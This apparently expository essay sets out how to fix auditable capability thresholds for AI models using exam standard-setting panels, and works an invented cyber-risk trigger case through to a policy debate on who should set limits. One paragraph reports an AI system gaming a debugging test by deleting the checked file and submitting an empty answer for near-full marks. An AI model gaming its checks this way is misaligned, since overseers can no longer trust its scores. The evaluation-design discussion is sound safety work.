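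The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more explanation. Companies that sign it must divide serious risks into tiers, usually by capability, and describe and justify those tiers in a framework that they give to the EU's AI Office. This requirement resembles Hambleton's request for a rationale. The code does not specify who should set the tiers or how to combine their judgments, so a company could offer a justification as thin as "well established and widely accepted" or as specific as the nursing board's dated account of the methods it rejected.

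## A documented, auditable procedure for an AI capability trigger

A developer or regulator could set a capability trigger much as a licensing board sets a pass mark. But measurement specialists wrote their criteria for tests that people take, so a trigger needs some extra rules. Two papers on AI testing supply several of them.

### From the decision to the threshold

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start with the decision that the test will inform. They should then describe the threat, identify the capability that would make the critical difference to an attacker, and only after that ask at what level that capability becomes dangerous.

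In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system's release. The official worries that software developers at power plants and other critical sites could use it to attack their employers. These developers can already program and know the site, so testing the system for those skills would add little. The test should instead measure whether the system can help them move from one computer to the next on the network without alerting its security software.

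Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be easy to measure and closely tied to the threat. They also want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it, which means settling disputes about the threshold while designing the test. Standard setters similarly ask for rules to be set before ratings begin. But the example sets the threshold at code that works 10 per cent of the time and gives no reason for choosing 10 over 5 or 30, which is the choice a standard-setting panel would start with.

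### Committing to a score before the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under one of its 28 criteria, a developer should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether it set those ranges before or after running the test. Under another, the developer should say whether it registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

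In a sample entry, science students score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer commits to treating a model's score below 60 per cent as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60 per cent or more leads only to further testing. A trigger could work the same way, with a lower cut score that starts an investigation and a higher one that requires safeguards.

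STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a highly flawed evaluation could still comply with it. Another of their sample entries describes eight biosecurity experts who agreed, after three rounds, that scores above 65 per cent were highly concerning. The entry gives the experts' backgrounds, but not how the organisers chose them or what each expert thought before the discussion. Standard 1.9 would require more on both points, so documenting a trigger requires STREAM for the test and the older criteria for the panel.

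### Ten steps

The table combines the two sets of criteria. Numbers after Hambleton's name refer to the twenty questions, and the last column lists rules with no direct source in the published criteria.

| Step and action | Record | Auditor's question | Published basis | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose: the adopting body names the harm to prevent and the action the trigger requires | Dated statement | Did the body sign it before the panel met? | Hambleton 7; Gekker and colleagues | – |
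| 2. Description: specialists describe a model that only just warrants the action | Every draft, with reasons for changes | Could two readers picture different models? | Hambleton 11 | The text says what help the model gets from people |
| 3. Tasks and method: staff try out the tasks and choose a rating method | Trial log, rejected options | Under what testing conditions does the cut score apply? | Hambleton 5, 6; McCaslin and colleagues | The conditions are part of the cut score |
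| 4. Panel: organisers recruit to written targets | Invitations, refusals, declared interests | Who is missing, and who pays the members? | Hambleton 1, 2, 8 | A limit on members with ties to developers |
| 5. Training: panelists practise and take a readiness check | Script, answers, repeat attempts | Did anyone start without passing? | Hambleton 10 | Nobody rates before passing |
| 6. Rounds: panelists rate alone, discuss, and rate alone again | All ratings, with reasons for changes | What happened just before a rating moved? | Hambleton 12; Standard 1.9 | Panelists do not see current models' scores |
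| 7. Aggregation: staff apply a formula fixed before round 1 | Dated formula, calculation | Does a recalculation give the same figure? | Hambleton 3, 16 | A large gap between subpanels blocks averaging |
| 8. Survey: panelists answer under private codes | Answers linked to ratings | Do the doubtful answers come from one end of the range? | Hambleton 17 | A question tests how they read the description |
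| 9. Adoption: the body accepts, changes or rejects the figure | Votes, dissents, reasons | Did the body know which models its choice would catch? | Zieky and Perie | An expiry date |
| 10. Report: staff publish the record and show hazardous parts to a reviewer | Report, list of withheld documents | Could another team repeat the work? | Hambleton 19; McCaslin and colleagues | – |

The trial in step 3 is especially important because models earn marks in ways that designers did not foresee. Gekker and colleagues cite a debugging task that gave marks for output that matched a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and scored almost full marks. Panelists would have rated how hard the debugging was, so their cut score would have been meaningless for that task.

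Panelists should not see current models' scores because a number they have just heard can influence their estimates. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an exercise in which about 180 people estimated the probability that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims, and the probability that they had more than 8 million. Those who answered the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. A panelist who hears that the newest model completed 22 tasks may likewise give an estimate closer to 22.

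For step 7, O'Hagan notes that an average of experts' separate answers may not match any individual's belief, so the report should give the spread as well as the average.

### What changes when the test taker is a model

Panelists may never have seen a borderline model, but the organisers can look for models known to fall on either side of the border. They could use uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI. For example, a regulator could ask ordinary software developers to cross a test network, half of them with a model's help. The model falls below the border if it makes no difference, and above it if nearly all the developers with its help succeed and nearly all the others fail. Panelists can then read transcripts from one model on each side, with names and total scores removed. Each study could take months, and if the two models differ widely in capability,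 panelists still have to imagine the border between them.

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators work to draw out its ability, whereas a nurse who wants a licence tries to do well. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of twenty tasks on each attempt, its expected score is 4 with one attempt per task, but about 13 if the evaluators allow five independent attempts per task and count the task as completed if any attempt succeeds.

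Repeating the test does not remove this kind of difference. For people, testers often assume that an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a more realistic formula for models:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here s(x) is the effect of the item's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as instructions given before the test. A thousand runs with the same confusing wording would give a very precise underestimate. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify such assumptions.

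The cut score should therefore specify its conditions, for example "24 of 40 tasks, each completed at least once in five attempts, with these tools and this computing budget". Evaluators should also try several wordings of each task and report the results for each wording. With three wordings and five attempts at each, the 40 tasks need 600 runs instead of 40. Somebody may still find a better technique after release, so the adopting body may want to set the trigger a few tasks lower.

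Some of the evidence could help an attacker, so the organisers can use vetted panelists in a secure room and publish a redacted sample task. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. Vetting shrinks the pool of panelists, and the public has to rely on the independent party's account of the withheld details.

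Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for developers or receive money from them, so banning all such ties could leave the panel without enough knowledge. The organisers can instead cap these members at, say, a quarter of each subpanel, exclude staff of any company with a model near the trigger, and report the ratings of people with and without ties separately. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu identifies research centres funded by the US government as a source of less conflicted experts. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they rely on government money rather than developers' money, which matters if the government also adopts the trigger.

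Developers may also release several models in the time it takes to convene one panel. A trigger describes a capability, so it does not need a new panel for each model, but its tasks become less useful as solutions leak into training data. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate a test suite's shelf life. The panel could rate sixty tasks, use forty and keep twenty secret as replacements, which would give each panelist 50% more work. A standing pool of trained panelists could rate further tasks in a day or two. The organisers would have to pay a retainer and replace some members each year, because people who always work together may develop the same blind spots.

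### A hypothetical trigger: 21 tasks or 27

In this invented case, a regulator wants AI developers to limit a model to vetted customers once it gives real help to a software developer who wants to damage an employer's network. The test suite has 40 tasks. According to the description, a borderline model working with such a person can usually cross a badly maintained network but often sets off an alarm on a well-maintained one.

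Sixteen panelists use the Angoff method in two subpanels of eight, with separate rooms and facilitators. Before the first round, the regulator registered three rules with an outside auditor:

- If the subpanels' averages differ by 4 tasks or fewer, staff average them.
- A larger gap blocks averaging and starts an inquiry.
- During an inquiry, the lower figure applies.

The limit of 4 came from a trial in which individual cut scores had a standard deviation of 4. The difference between the averages of two groups of eight has a standard error of 4 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2, so chance alone would produce a gap above 4 about one time in twenty.

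The subpanels recommend 21 and 27. The gap of 6 is too large to use the average of 24, so 21 applies for now. In the survey, panelists then choose which of three short portraits matches the borderline model. Five choose a model that carries out the whole attack without human help, which does not match the description.

| | Read the description as intended | Misread it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpanel A | 7 people, average 20 | 1 person, at 28 | 21 |
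| Subpanel B | 4 people, average 22 | 4 people, average 32 | 27 |

The auditor recalculates these figures and finds no error. Among the eleven who understood the description, the subpanels differ by only 2 tasks, so the misreading explains most of the gap. The auditor also asks why four of the five who misread it were in the same room. At least four of them would land in the same room by chance 28 per cent of the time, so the grouping proves little by itself.

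According to the records from room B, a panelist asked after the first round whether a person would be helping the model, and the facilitator departed from the script and said to assume that it worked alone. This answer may explain why four panelists there misread the description. Their average rose from 23 in the first round to 32 in the second. The fifth panelist who misread it, in room A, had been at 28 from the start. The readiness check had no question about human help, so it could not have caught this misunderstanding.

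The regulator's rules do not allow it to drop the five and average the rest, which would give 20.7. Three of the five are also the panel's only specialists in defending networks. If the regulator retrained only those five, they would learn that their cut scores were too high.

The auditor therefore recommends that all sixteen panelists repeat the training, the rounds and the survey, with a clearer description, a new readiness question and a different facilitator in room B. The purpose, tasks, testing conditions, panel and formula can stay the same. Because the panelists now know the earlier results, the regulator also recruits eight new people as a check. The repeat takes five weeks and produces cut scores of 22 and 24, and the new group sets 23.

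The regulator's record of its decision reads:

| Date | Cut score | Decided by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | None (21 and 27) | Panel, first meeting | Gap above 4 |
| 9 March | 21, interim | Rule registered on 2 February | The lower figure applies during an inquiry |
| 13 April | 23 | Panel, second meeting | Average of 22 and 24 |
| 27 April | 21, for one year | Regulator, five votes to two | Missing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a safe one |

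The two members who voted against add a paragraph saying that a trigger of 21 would restrict models the panel considered acceptable. In May, a developer tests a new model, and it completes 22 tasks, which is over the regulator's trigger but would have been under the panel's. The developer can fairly complain that the regulator overruled its own experts, and the regulator has to defend the difference of two tasks. But the dates make it hard to argue that the regulator chose 21 to catch this model.

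### Who should decide

In December, Microsoft argued in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release. Governments would also set graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research autonomously, with stronger limits as capability and risk increase. They would draw on the industry's existing standards and expertise from the start but keep authority over requirements and "consequential decisions". Each limit would need a trigger, and if officials simply adopted the industry's existing thresholds, developers would in effect have set the triggers.

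In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that developers should share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a work of the same title, quotes them as saying that these limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes, a critic, takes this to mean that there are no limits. A limit is certainly weak if the people who set it can move it, though it would be stronger if they had to register each change and the reason for it.

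In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests perplexity as a scale for these limits and wants developers to compare models by it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 0.69 in this case.

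The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The proposal comes close to a cut score without a performance standard. Pachocki could reply that nobody can describe a surprise in advance, and that is a good reason to let such a score start an investigation. It is harder to see how a panel could justify a particular number as a stopping point.

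The scale also has technical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 150, their scores (loss per fragment) are 0.76 and 0.51. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, added on 4 December that each company measures the score on its own private code. Kaplan also noted that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because the difference arose in later training. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which would partly address these problems.

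According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. But OpenAI does not want to leave everything to developers. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and for national and international standards that complement each other.

Others have argued over how far to trust companies to regulate themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler) calls for a way to ensure that the companies' decisions serve the public interest. A possible middle course is a body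 like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that such a body's success would depend on design choices that officials and companies were already making in July.

Government control does not guarantee a separation of roles either. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for powerful cyber models and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that nobody outside can catch errors, and wants the federally funded research centres to act as assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money. It would also give the agencies an outside opinion that they would have to answer, which they now lack.

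Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that choosing an acceptable risk is a political decision, and that the person making it may have billions invested in going ahead. Aviation offers a way to divide the work, in which the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the limit and engineers estimate whether an aircraft meets it. Murray and colleagues note that the American regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

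The same division of roles would suit AI triggers. A publicly accountable body would invite comments on the purpose and, if it is safe to publish, the description. It would then decide how much harm is tolerable. Experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that level, and developers would provide technical advice and access to models. The public would have little direct say over the 40 tasks, which few people could judge. Until a law creates such a body, a developer could ask an outside group to approve the level of harm and publish any disagreement.

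### Speed and false authority

Setting a first trigger could easily take three months, and the repeat in the hypothetical case added five weeks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers' safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret test results before a release. No one could recruit and train a panel and collect its ratings in that time, but no one would have to, because the trigger should exist before the model does. Checking a new model against it takes only as long as running the tests.

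The objection is stronger when a dangerous capability appears that nobody has described. The adopting body then needs a provisional trigger within days, perhaps from five or six experts who rate alone and write down their reasons. The body should set the figure low, label it provisional and let it expire after three months unless a full panel confirms it. Some harmless models would face restrictions in the meantime because the body would be acting before the evidence is in.

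More seriously, the procedure could give guesses undeserved authority. Freese warns that enough numbers can make a political choice look like an engineering problem with a correct answer. Experts are also often overconfident. In the studies O'Hagan reviews, as few as 65 per cent of the ranges that people gave with 95 per cent confidence contained the true value. A range of 20 to 26 around the panel's 23 could therefore be too narrow, even if every panelist gave it in good faith.

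O'Hagan argues that science cannot do without judgments, so people should make them as carefully as they can. A developer that avoids numbers still has to guess whether a model "significantly" helps an attacker, and may do so after seeing the results. Critics can at least test a recorded estimate. If a later uplift study shows that a model that completes 17 tasks already gives real help, they can identify which ratings were wrong and ask for a new cut score.

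The adopting body can still misuse the number. The regulator in the example would do so if it said that experts found models scoring below 21 to be safe, because the panelists never estimated how much harm those models could do. It can truthfully say that sixteen people, after one failed attempt, put the borderline at about 23 tasks under stated conditions, and that it chose 21 to be cautious.
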